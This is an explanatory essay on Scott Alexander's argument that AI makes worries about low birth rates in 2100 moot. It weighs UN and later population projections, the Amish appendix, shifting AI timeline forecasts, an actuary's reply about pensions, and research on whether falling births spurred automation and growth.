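# Scott Alexander's argument that AI makes underpopulation worries moot

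## What did Scott Alexander argue about falling birth rates?

In August 2022, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He used "underpopulation" to mean the harms that people expect from low birth rates in much of the world, whether these come from a smaller population or an older one. He argued that the harms will be slower and milder than many fear. Near the end, he added what he called his real argument, that AI, or failing that some other technology, will probably change the world so much before 2100 that it is a mistake to worry about its population in that year.

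Falling birth rates were in the news that summer, largely because of Elon Musk. In December 2021 he had told a Wall Street Journal event that civilization would "crumble" unless people had more children (Hou, 2021). On July 7, 2022, hours after the press revealed that he had fathered twins with an employee of his company Neuralink, he wrote on Twitter that he was doing his best "to help the underpopulation crisis" (Fortune, 2022). Pope Francis called low fertility a "social emergency" the same year (Weil, 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*). Pronatalism, the view that societies should encourage births, was also gaining followers among wealthy technologists. Business Insider reported that some of them were having large families and funding new fertility technology. Demographers disputed predictions of collapse. In Christensen's CNN report, *Elon Musk thinks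 the population will collapse. Demographers say it's not happening*, Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, said that Musk was "better off making cars and engineering" than predicting population.

### Why numbers keep rising after fertility falls

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current age-specific birth rates. The global rate fell from about 5 in 1950 to 2.3 in 2021, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2022* (2022). The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population steady without migration. It would be close to 2 if every child survived to have children, but it is about 2.1 in rich countries and higher where more children die, according to Our World in Data's *Population momentum* (2019). By 2022, two-thirds of humanity lived in places with fertility below 2.1.

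A population can keep growing after fertility drops below replacement. The number of births depends on how many children each woman has and how many women are of childbearing age, and the second number reflects birth rates from decades ago. Suppose a country where everyone lives to 90 has three million people under 30, two million between 30 and 60, and one million older. From now on, each generation has just enough children to replace itself. Thirty years later there are three million new children, the older groups have grown to three million and two million, and the total has risen from six million to eight. It reaches nine million thirty years after that, then stops growing. Demographers call this lag population momentum, and the UN attributed to it two-thirds of the growth it expected up to 2050. Momentum can also prolong a decline. After a few small generations there are few potential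 mothers, so the population would not stop shrinking at once even if fertility returned to 2.1 children per woman.

### What Alexander took from the projections

Alexander calls the claim that underpopulation could drive humanity extinct "100% false". He accepts the weaker claim that it could make life unpleasant in some countries, but would not put that at the top of any list of worries.

Alexander used population projections to argue that falling birth rates would not lead to extinction. He wrote that world population would keep rising for about 80 years, mostly because of high birth rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Growth might stop a little after 2100, and the total would take centuries to fall below its 2022 level, if it ever did. His timeline for growth was already slightly out of date. The UN's 2019 projections showed growth through 2100, but its 2022 projections, released about three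 weeks before his post, showed a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086 (Bish, 2022, *A breakdown of the United nation’s world population prospects 2022 Report*). Some later projections put the peak even earlier.

An earlier population peak does not bring extinction much closer. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be a little over 70% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a world of 8 billion people would still have about 280 million.

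Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that low fertility could contribute to extinction indirectly, a risk this arithmetic leaves out. If fertility rates that are already normal in much of the world lasted, humanity would shrink faster and further than most people realise, and a small population could succumb to a threat that a large one would survive. Alexander does not discuss this risk, and "100% false" is too strong a verdict on it, though it is centuries away.

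For single countries he gives rounded figures:

| Country | 2022 | 2100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 million | 430 million | +30% |
| United Kingdom | 60 million | 80 million | +33% |
| India | 1.3 billion | 1.6 billion | +23% |
| Brazil | 210 million | 190 million | −10% |
| Germany | 80 million | 70 million | −13% |
| China | 1.4 billion | 800 million | −43% |
| Japan | 125 million | 70 million | −44% |

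Immigration accounts for most of the American and British growth. India's population rises to 1.8 billion around 2060 before it declines. Alexander considers the Brazilian and German losses gentle for a span of almost eighty years, but concedes that China and Japan will lose a lot of people.

Alexander responds to worries about China and Japan by comparing their projected populations with past ones. In the early 1900s there were about 500 million Chinese and 50 million Japanese, and many Americans and Europeans were terrified of their numbers. The projected totals for 2100, though lower than today's, are well above those. The UN's 2024 edition cut its projection for China to 633 million (Los Angeles Times, 2024), which is still more than 500 million. Alexander makes a similar comparison for native-born white Americans, whose number he expects to fall from 200 million to 140 million. That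 was roughly their number in the 1960s, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* to warn that the world already held too many people. Alexander asks why totals that observers found frighteningly high when populations were growing should seem frighteningly low when they are shrinking.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks 800 million Chinese people are too few in themselves. It is a weaker reply to most economists, who worry about aging. China's population in 1920 was mostly children and young adults, while in 2100 a far larger share will be pensioners. Alexander recognizes this, and he next discusses the make-up of populations rather than their size.

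Alexander writes that where immigration is high, much of the talk about underpopulation is better understood as concern about ethnic change, a concern he does not consider racist. He also argues that average genetic intelligence is falling slowly because less educated people have more children, by perhaps 0.3 IQ points a decade according to an estimate from Iceland. He acknowledges that researchers dispute whether this decline is happening. He expects an ageing population to mean later retirement and some hardship. He thinks that if educated countries lost about 30% of their population, the effect on innovation would be small compared with the other forces slowing science.

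### "In The Short-To-Medium Run, We're All Dead"

Alexander admits that these answers may sound half-hearted, and that a critic could ask about 2200 or 2300 instead. His reply is the ninth and last numbered part of the post, with a title that plays on John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He wrote it as loose and partly joking prose. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

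1. Low birth rates will do only moderate harm before 2100. Anything worse would come around that date or in later centuries.
2. If nothing else kills humanity first, there will probably be a technological singularity before 2100. AI is the likeliest cause and genetic engineering for intelligence is the next. The chance that both fail to bring one is perhaps 5–10%.
3. A singularity is, by definition, a change so deep that speculating about what follows it is not worthwhile.
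4. Even if the changes fall short of that, they will probably be large enough to swamp the effects of low birth rates.
5. The small remaining chance of a world without such changes does not deserve much thought.
6. Therefore underpopulation in 2100 is not worth worrying about.

The first eight parts of the post present step 1. The rest of the argument depends on it, because if low birth rates did serious damage in the 2040s, a claim about 2100 would not address that damage.

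The forecast is in step 2. Alexander gives one other number, "even odds" that 2050 "happens", by which he seems to mean that it arrives as a year people today would recognise. That leaves about a 50% chance of a singularity or some other catastrophe within 28 years of his writing. Together the two figures are bolder than either looks alone, because they imply that if the world is still ordinary in 2050, there is an 80–90% chance that it will stop being so in the next fifty years. He does not derive either figure in the post, and the tone suggests rough personal estimates. Whether a chance of one in ten or one in twenty is small enough to ignore, as in step 5, depends more on priorities than on demography.

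Alexander closes by comparing worry about underpopulation in 2100 to worry about underpopulation on Mars. He adapts the line from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of hostile AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars to argue that the fear was premature. Alexander instead treats AI as the near event and population decline as the remote one. The joke slightly misstates his reasoning, though. He says 2100 is too far off to think about, but a child born in 2022 has a fair chance of living to see it. His argument depends on the expectation that something enormous will happen before then, and it would fail if AI progress stopped for good and genetic engineering failed to develop.

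In steps 2 and 3, Alexander doesn't claim that the enormous thing will be good. He pictures 2050 as a cloud of microscopic death robots that used to be the solar system and has spread as far as Sirius B. A shortage of workers wouldn't matter in that future because no people would be left. It also wouldn't matter if machines did all the work and every pensioner lived in comfort. His conclusion covers both futures, along with everything between them that nobody can picture now. He is therefore not promising that AI will pay for pensions. Calling a problem moot is a weaker claim than calling it solved, and it is compatible with a great deal of fear about AI.

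Step 4 is different because it requires the technology to help. Alexander's examples are engineering that lets parents choose a child's intelligence, which would reverse any genetic decline, and an economy in which rich countries no longer run short of labour. This fallback relies on a less extreme forecast than the singularity, but the technology must also go reasonably well and its benefits must reach ageing countries.

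Much of the post holds even if the AI argument is wrong. The country projections, the historical comparison, the distinction between shrinking and ageing, and the expectation that people will retire later rest on demography alone. Alexander's point about labour is partly that nobody can consistently fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines, which is persuasive only to someone who already expects a good deal of automation. Without the AI argument, the post would support a milder and more ordinary position, that low birth rates are a real burden, heaviest in East Asia, but one that arrives slowly and does not threaten the species.

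### The Amish appendix

That position still leaves a gap, because if fertility stays below replacement forever, the population will eventually fall to zero. In an appendix, Alexander sets aside the singularity and concludes that if current trends continued to 2200 and 2300, "the Amish take over the world".

Alexander argues that low fertility is a trait of particular groups. As those groups dwindle, high-fertility groups make up a growing share of the population, and the average birth rate rises again. One of his examples is the Amish, a Christian community that restricts its use of modern technology. He says they have about seven children per family, few leave, and their population doubles every twenty years. He cites a 2019 projection that they would outnumber the current US population in 215 years. MAP Ministry's *Amish Projected To Overtake The Current US Population In 215 Years* (2019)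 summarises that projection and gives a doubling time of 19.63 years. Alexander then assumes that the rest of the country levels off at 430 million in 2100. By 2250 there would also be 450 million Amish and 100 million Orthodox Jews, whose numbers grow almost as fast, for a total of about a billion.

His inputs were a little high. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compared census survey data with the directories that Amish communities print of their own households, and both gave just over six children per woman. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 421,200 Amish in North America. Small changes in the growth rate move the projection for 2250 by hundreds of millions. Doubling the 2026 population every twenty years gives about 990 million, more than twice Alexander's figure. But the college's counts grew by 32% between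 2017 and 2026, or a doubling every 22 years, which gives about 446 million, almost exactly his figure. The latest year's growth of 2.5% would mean a doubling every 28 years and only about 105 million Amish in 2250, though one year's estimate is too noisy to rely on.

A population can shrink in the long run even if it includes a high-fertility minority. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) model a population with a high-fertility group and a low-fertility group. Each woman in the high-fertility group has *F* daughters, and a share *p* of those daughters keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group multiplies by *p* × *F* each generation. When that product is below 1, the group shrinks, and eventually so does the whole population. For example, if women in the group have 1.2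 daughters each, which is above replacement, but only 80% of those daughters keep the group's habits, the product is 0.96.

The Amish pass this test easily. A mother of six has about three daughters, and Elizabethtown College puts retention at 85% or more, so about 2.55 of those daughters stay Amish. The Amish population would begin to decline only if families shrank to fewer than about 2.4 children at 85% retention, or if more than two-thirds of children left at the present family size.

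Whether those numbers can last is less clear. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and that it fell about as fast among religious Americans as among non-religious ones. Stone and colleagues see at most a very modest decline among the Amish, with some signs that couples in the less strict churches have begun to limit births. Their data cover about two decades, but the argument in the appendix requires the numbers to hold for more than two centuries. It also requires a way of life built around farms and small congregations to survive a thousandfold increase in population. Alexander's assurance that "the Amish never change" is hard to believe over that span.

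His broader idea applies to any group that has enough children and keeps enough of them, not only the Amish. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach a similar result with a model of how parents pass on their culture, fitted to American and world data. In the model, high-fertility groups that keep their members gain share until the total population grows again, and extinction is unlikely even if every country is below replacement today. This is good support for the appendix as an answer to extinction, though such a model has to assume that cultures will go on holding their members much as they do now. It does little to answer the weaker worry, because the Amish rarely go on to higher education. A country that was half Amish would have plenty of children but few new scientists unless Amish habits changed.

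## Will AI transform the economy before low birth rates do serious harm?

Alexander's argument compares when population growth will end with when an upheaval, most likely from AI, might occur. In 2022, he put the first a little after 2100 and gave the second even odds of happening by 2050. Forecasters now expect both sooner.

### The population peak has moved closer

The UN (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier. Alexander's date was therefore at least fifteen years too late, though a fall of about 1% by the end of the century fits his view that the change will be slow. The UN postponed its next projections from July 2026 to 2027, partly because of cuts in foreign aid, according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day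 2026 offers little cheer* (2026). The cuts also threaten the household surveys that best measure fertility in countries without birth registers.

Two papers suggest that even the UN's date is decades too late. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility for the first time. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*, put world fertility at 2.25 in 2023, against a replacement rate of 2.18, and expect it to fall below replacement at about the present. The papers share an author, Patrick Norrick, so their findings are not fully independent.

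The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a much later date, around 2050, for world fertility to fall below replacement, but much of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. The article uses the rich-country replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman. The worldwide rate is nearer 2.2, partly because some parents in countries such as China and Vietnam abort or kill girls. The article gives current world fertility as 2.24. If fertility fell in a straight line from there to 2.1 in 2050, it would pass 2.2 in about 2032.

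Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories since 1950, splitting each one's fertility into a worldwide part and its own trend. The worldwide part peaked in 1978. Today's declines come from the national trends, of which 219 are falling and none is levelling off. The declines are concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whose births kept the average up in the standard projections. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that, on these figures, the world's population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

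Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. That implies these countries recorded some 16 million births, at most an eighth of the world's yearly total, and they presumably exclude much of Africa, where the UN expects most of the growth. The 2056 date is an extrapolation and could be off by many years. But the last two editions of the UN's projections both moved the peak earlier, and Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where women's lifetime births have fallen low, they have not later recovered. The peak seems likely to come between the 2050s and the 2080s.

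Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick add the caveat that "all of this could change with AI or shifts in population composition." Alexander raises both possibilities when he discusses a technological singularity and the growth of high-fertility groups such as the Amish.

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the alarm about low birth rates is misplaced. Writing as John Q (2025) in *Are pro-natalists living on the same planet?*, he uses the UN's population scenarios. Every scenario the UN considers plausible leaves more people in 2100 than there are now. Even in his extreme case, where the entire world becomes like South Korea, the population falls only to 6 billion. That was the population in 2000, and he doesn't remember a shortage of people then. He adds that the number of people aged 25 to 69 will stay roughly stable. He prefers that measure of the workforce to the usual 15 to 64 because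 people now study for longer and retire later.

Quiggin's figure of six billion is too high for the case he describes. The outer lines on the UN's charts normally assume half a child more or less per woman than the central projection, so even the lower line stays far above South Korea's rate of about 0.8. The world has roughly 134 million births a year. If fertility dropped at once from 2.25 to 0.8 children per woman, births would fall to about 48 million a year, then to about 18 million a generation later. Adding up the likely survivors gives 3 to 4 billion people in 2100, around four in five of them over 45. Nobody expects so sudden a drop, and a gradual one would leave more people. Quiggin is right that the population will stay large this century on any likely path, but neither his total nor Alexander's comparison with the early 1900s accounts for how old those people will be.

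Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, has extended a standard set of population projections to 2300. In his central scenario, which assumes fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, the steep decline comes after 2100. According to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the population peaks around 2080, loses 2.4% by 2100 and then falls by 58%, to about 4.2 billion. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. Even leaving AI aside, that range gives some support to Alexander's reluctance to speculate about distant centuries.

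In some countries, the population is already falling or is expected to start falling well before 2100. The UN counts 63 countries and areas where the population has peaked, including China, Germany and Japan, and expects their combined population to fall by 14% over thirty years. Singapore's fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, and its government expects the number of citizens to start falling by the early 2040s unless new measures work.

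### AI forecasts have moved too

In 2022, most researchers put even odds later than Alexander's date of 2050. That summer Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave even odds by about 2060. When the survey was repeated a year later with 2,778 researchers, the date was thirteen years earlier, 2047 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

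Alexander's own AI timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, shortened by more than that. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others. It is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and superintelligent systems follow soon after. In one ending the AIs kill everyone, and in the other a small group of people controls them. Alexander mainly turned the group's forecasts into readable prose. When he introduced the scenario on his blog, he put his own median somewhat later than 2027, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is still about twenty years before the 2050 date in his underpopulation post.

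The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, shortened its forecasts again in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the forecaster who expected the first milestone soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, is narrow support for such a large change.

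METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides broader evidence. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

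Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do a year's programming unaided without changing much in a nursing home or a tax office. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, though it also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*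 (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic effects to take decades.

If they take until 2055, Alexander's claim about 2100 still holds easily, because the world would change long before then. His claim that little harm comes first would be harder to defend, because Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak would arrive at about the same time as the AI economy, and Japan, South Korea and Italy would have aged for almost thirty more years.

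In 2022, the date by which Alexander gave even odds of an upheaval was at least fifty years before the projected end of population growth. The date in his later forecast is still about fifty years before the UN's current projected peak. If population peaks in 2056 instead, the gap is about twenty-five years, and slow adoption of AI could delay the upheaval by that long.

### Mary Pat Campbell's reply

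Low birth rates can cause trouble before a population peaks. Alexander expected the main effect to be later retirement. In a 2022 reply, *Against "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries"*, the actuary Mary Pat Campbell asked who would pay for his retirement. She argued that pensions depend on a growing number of taxpayers, so slower growth is enough to damage them.

Campbell starts by arguing that low birth rates can hurt private savings too. Retired people live by selling assets to other people, or on income that other people's work generates. If there are fewer of those people, some assets lose value. Houses are the obvious example, since most people want only one or two. She doubts that labour productivity will grow fast enough to make up the difference.

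Social Security, the American state pension, depends more directly on current workers. Employees and employers each pay 6.2% of wages up to a cap, and Congress last raised that rate 32 years before she wrote. She expects Congress to remove the cap before it raises the rate again. She also cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that deaths will outnumber births in the United States from 2043. Immigration would still keep the population growing, but she considers the migration figures the least reliable part of the projection.

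Her strongest material concerns the pensions that states and cities owe their employees. Many of these funds are short of money even though employers have paid every contribution the actuaries calculated, because the calculations assume a growing tax base that will pay more later. CalPERS, which serves California's public employees, was fully funded in 2001 and never got back to that level, despite a long rise in the stock market. The shortfalls are hard to fix because many states would have to amend their constitutions to cut benefits, and because public employees defend their pensions more energetically than taxpayers resist the cost.

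Campbell gives three examples of what happens when the taxpayers disappear:

- Detroit cut the payments of people who had already retired.
- Prichard, a small city in Alabama, paid no pensions for more than a year, and Campbell says that a few people killed themselves.
- Puerto Rico also broke promises, although the federal government sent money.

She expects no outside rescuer for many of the ailing state funds.

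Campbell wrote that the Social Security trust fund would run out "in about a decade", and that estimate has held up. *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the program's trustees now expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032. Benefits would then fall by 22% unless Congress acted. If Congress let the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund, the money would last until the third quarter of 2034, and revenue would then cover 83% of benefits. The trustees have also lowered their assumed future fertility rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which reduces their long-term estimates of workers and tax receipts.

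Campbell responds only to Alexander's section on ageing, not to his singularity argument. She may not need to address that argument, because the crisis she predicts would come long before 2100.

### What more births could do about it

The places she cites, Detroit and Puerto Rico, lost taxpayers mainly because people moved away, rather than because of low birth rates. Moving away can empty a city much faster than low fertility can shrink a country. Her examples still show how pension promises fail once the tax base is gone, and that people who have already retired can bear the loss.

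Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who reads her reply as a case for more births. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary of research on local economies in the United States, counts twenty years between a change in the birth rate and those children entering the workforce. By that count, a child born in 2027 would start work in 2047, and one who goes to university would pay little tax before the end of the 2040s. Until then the child adds to public spending on schools and health care, and a parent may work less. A baby boom starting in 2027 would give the trust fund no new workers by 2032, because the oldest children would be five. For the same reason, the trustees' lower fertility assumption can have had almost no effect on the 2032 date.

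Tax and benefit changes would work much faster. Social Security paid out $1.60 trillion in 2025 and took in $1.45 trillion, including $69 billion in interest on its reserves. Excluding interest, the gap was about $220 billion. Payroll taxes raised $1.32 trillion at a combined rate of 12.4%, so raising the rate by about two percentage points would have closed the gap that year, though later years will need a larger increase. Campbell doubts that Musk's children do much for the growth rate but says they "surely couldn't hurt". She would prefer tax reforms, either paying for Social Security out of income tax or removing the cap on taxable wages without raising high earners' benefits.

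Governments also struggle to raise birth rates. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, yet births there have dropped below 30,000 for the first time. Geruso and Spears note that such policies can greatly affect a single year's figures without substantially changing how many children women have over their lives.

Alexander's AI argument is stronger against birth subsidies than against worries about pensions, because children take about twenty years to start working. To prevent the 2032 shortfall, AI would have to raise tax receipts within six years. That is tight even on the AI Futures Project's timeline and very unlikely on Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's. AI might even reduce payroll tax receipts if it replaced workers. But a child born in 2027 would work from about 2047 until the mid-2090s, so even if AI didn't transform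 the economy until 2060, most of that child's career would come afterward.

Pronatalists can reply that the lag is a reason to start early. If a country waits until 2047 to find out whether AI has solved its labour shortage, it will need another twenty years to raise new workers. It could still admit workers from abroad, and a nurse who arrives at 25 pays tax in the same year. The case for starting early is therefore strongest in countries such as Japan, where births are few and immigration is low.

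## Could AI replace the missing workers, taxpayers and researchers?

Alexander treats the worry about ageing as a worry about a labour shortage. Many people who share it also expect machines to put millions out of work, and he finds the two fears inconsistent. "You really have to choose one or the other," he writes on Astral Codex Ten, and he chooses unemployment. He adds that a labour shortage helps workers, because employers must offer better pay and conditions, and that it pushes firms to invent labour-saving machines. Some historians trace the Industrial Revolution to high wages in England.

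The dilemma holds for a single job in a single year, where there can't be both too many workers and too few. But a country can have too many translators and too few care workers, because AI is much better at handling text than at lifting a frail person out of bed. Some translators would retrain, but that takes time. A shortage and a surplus can also come one after the other. Japan could run short of workers in the 2030s and have too many in the 2050s, and the later surplus wouldn't help someone who needed care in 2035.

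A pension fund financed by a payroll tax can lose revenue if the workforce shrinks or if machines reduce total wages. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, pays 60 of them as wages, and takes 12.4% of wages for pensions, which is the American payroll tax rate. The fund receives 7.4 units. If the workforce shrinks by a tenth and pay per worker stays the same, it receives 6.7. If instead machines raise output to 120 but cut total wages to 50, it receives 6.2, which is less than in the labour shortage even though the country's output has risen by a fifth.

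Alexander's reply therefore holds for the supply of goods and services, but not for the funding problem Campbell raised. If machines do the work, there will be enough for pensioners to live on, but the income will go to whoever owns the machines. A government would have to tax profits, consumption or wealth to pass that income on to pensioners.

The United States shows early signs of such a shift. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. AI may not be the main cause, and a smaller share of a growing economy can still mean higher pay. But the fall is consistent with a review of models of AI and growth by the economists Philip Trammell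 and Anton Korinek, who concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth and lower labour's share.

### What happened where births fell

Alexander's remark about labour-saving inventions can be tested because birth rates have been falling in many places for decades. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares the birth rates of 107 countries in 1950, measured as births per 100 people, with the growth in their output per working-age adult between 1970 and 2020. The comparison adjusts for how rich each country was in 1970 and how many younger and older workers it had. The twenty-year gap gives the babies time to reach working age and makes it less likely that growth caused the low birth rate instead of the other way round.

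Countries with lower birth rates in 1950 grew faster. A rate one point lower was associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult by 2020. The American rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below the Mexican one, a gap that on this estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in the two countries' later growth.

The researchers found a similar pattern across 722 local labour markets in the United States. According to NBER, wages grew about 15 log points (roughly 16%) more between 1960 and 2020 in areas where the 1940 birth rate was one point lower. The wage measure holds the mix of ages, education, sex and race constant. Total output across countries and total earnings across American areas showed no significant link with birth rates.

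Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a birth rate one point lower leaves the working-age population about 15% smaller after fifty years. Since wages are about 60% of income, that alone should cut output by around 9%. But productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain, was about 16% higher, which made up for the loss. They think firms short of young workers adopted machines to do their work. Countries with fewer births exported more high-tech goods and had a larger share of patents in computing. Their share of automation patents also rose, though that estimate is less precise. More women in work, better schooling and the move out of farming did not explain much of the result.

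One test uses deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of a shortage of young workers from that of a smaller population, since soldiers were mostly young men while civilian deaths fell across all ages. Among 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the 1935 population were associated with about 9.5% higher income per person in 1985. The same share of civilian deaths was associated with about 3.5% lower income, although this second estimate could be due to chance. With so few countries, a handful that lost many soldiers and then grew quickly for other reasons could produce the whole pattern.

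If the study is right, Alexander doesn't need a singularity to answer the labour worry, because ordinary automation was enough to keep total output up between 1970 and 2020, and today's machines are much more capable. But in the study's model, automation also poses a problem for pensions, since it lowers what younger workers can earn relative to a world without it, while the gains go to capital and to older, skilled workers.

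### How far the result can stretch

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, doubts the result for countries because it weakens as the researchers add controls. With education, urbanisation and region all included, the estimate for the full fifty years shrinks from 23 log points to 4, with a margin of error several times larger. Smith warns that other differences between countries, such as their institutions, could explain the rest. He doesn't discuss another estimate that partly supports the result. When the researchers used two 25-year periods and gave populous countries more weight, the estimate stayed at 32 log points with every control included. But China and India dominate that version, so it shows less about countries in general.

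He also objects to how the study presents its finding on total output, because failing to find a loss doesn't show that there was none. The cross-country estimate supports his objection. Its margin of error runs from output about 22% lower to about 30% higher for each one-point drop in the birth rate, so it doesn't rule out a large loss.

Smith objects that people move between American cities. Boston had few births in 1940 and later grew rich, but talented people from places like Gary, Indiana, also moved there, as did the industries that wanted to hire them. Wages in Boston would then have risen whatever its birth rate had been. The researchers adjust for education, but this accounts for only part of the effect of talented people moving, because people with the same degree can differ greatly in skill.

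Smith also notes a tension with some of Daron Acemoglu's earlier work, which warned that AI on its current path would push down wages without raising productivity much. That kind of automation could not pay for an ageing population. The two positions are compatible if some machines greatly raise output and others only replace workers at slightly lower cost, but then the outcome depends on which kind firms adopt.

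Even a perfect study of the past might not apply to South Korea in 2050. The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comment for journalists, asked three researchers about the paper. In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026), they disagreed about how convincing the historical evidence is and were unsure whether the findings apply to the present decline. Klaus Prettner, a macroeconomist in Vienna, approved of the methods. He thinks the study plausibly shows that past falls in births did not hold back economic growth, and he says other forces also help ageing countries, including higher employment and better education.

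The main argument against extrapolating from the study is that future population declines could be much larger than those it covers. In a passage that Smith quotes, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who estimates that world population will peak in the 2050s, calculates that a population keeps about 40% of its people after a century at 1.56 children per woman, but only about 3.5% at 0.75. The study's data include many countries with falling birth rates, but none where fertility stayed near 0.75 for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their evidence for the role of technology is indirect and that firms may respond differently in another period.

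That last caution can count for or against Alexander. Past automation suited factories, where young workers were common. AI can also do office work, and AI companies are developing it whether or not Japan has a shortage of clerks. His argument is again weakest on physical care. Demand for care rises fastest as a population ages, and the historical record is least useful as a guide there.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

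Machines that fill vacancies keep an economy going, but long-run growth also needs new ideas. Alexander accepts that fewer people will have fewer ideas, but argues that this loss will hardly matter compared with the growing difficulty of making discoveries. He writes that the number of researchers has risen about tenfold since the early 1900s, while science has moved at the same speed or a little slower. If the number of researchers stopped growing, he would therefore expect science to move at about 10% of its present speed by 2100, or 7% if educated countries also lost 30% of their people. He finds it hard to worry about the difference, and says that the tenfold figure is a guess and probably far off.

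Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a gloomier conclusion by following the decline past 2100. In Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, each person works and also has a small chance of coming up with something new. An idea, unlike a loaf of bread, can serve any number of people at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas. In his simplest version, that stock grows at a rate proportional to the population:

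growth rate of ideas = α × N

Here *N* is the number of people and α measures how productive they are at finding ideas. A steady population gives steady growth forever. If the population shrinks, growth slows with it and eventually stops.

Suppose the population falls by 1% a year, and research effort falls with it. This year supplies one year of today's research effort, next year 0.99, and the year after about 0.98. All future years together add up to only about 100 years of today's effort, half of it in the first seventy. If ideas now raise income per person by 1% a year, income per person would level off permanently at about 2.7 times what it is today.

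Jones's other version includes Alexander's point that discovery gets harder:

growth rate of ideas = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

*A* is the stock of ideas already found, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as that stock grows. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Jones uses estimates of about 3 for β when λ is 1, so doubling the stock of ideas means that the same growth rate requires eight times as much research. The table applies his formulas to an economy where ideas now add 1% a year to income.

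| Population | Do ideas get harder to find? | Growth after 100 years | Eventual income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | No | 1% a year | No limit |
| Falling 1% a year | No | 0.37% a year | 2.7 times today's |
| Steady | Yes | 0.25% a year | No limit, but ever slower growth |
| Falling 1% a year | Yes | 0.13% a year | 1.6 times today's |

With slightly different values for λ and β, the last figure rises to 1.9. In this model, a small population can keep getting richer indefinitely, as long as it stops shrinking.

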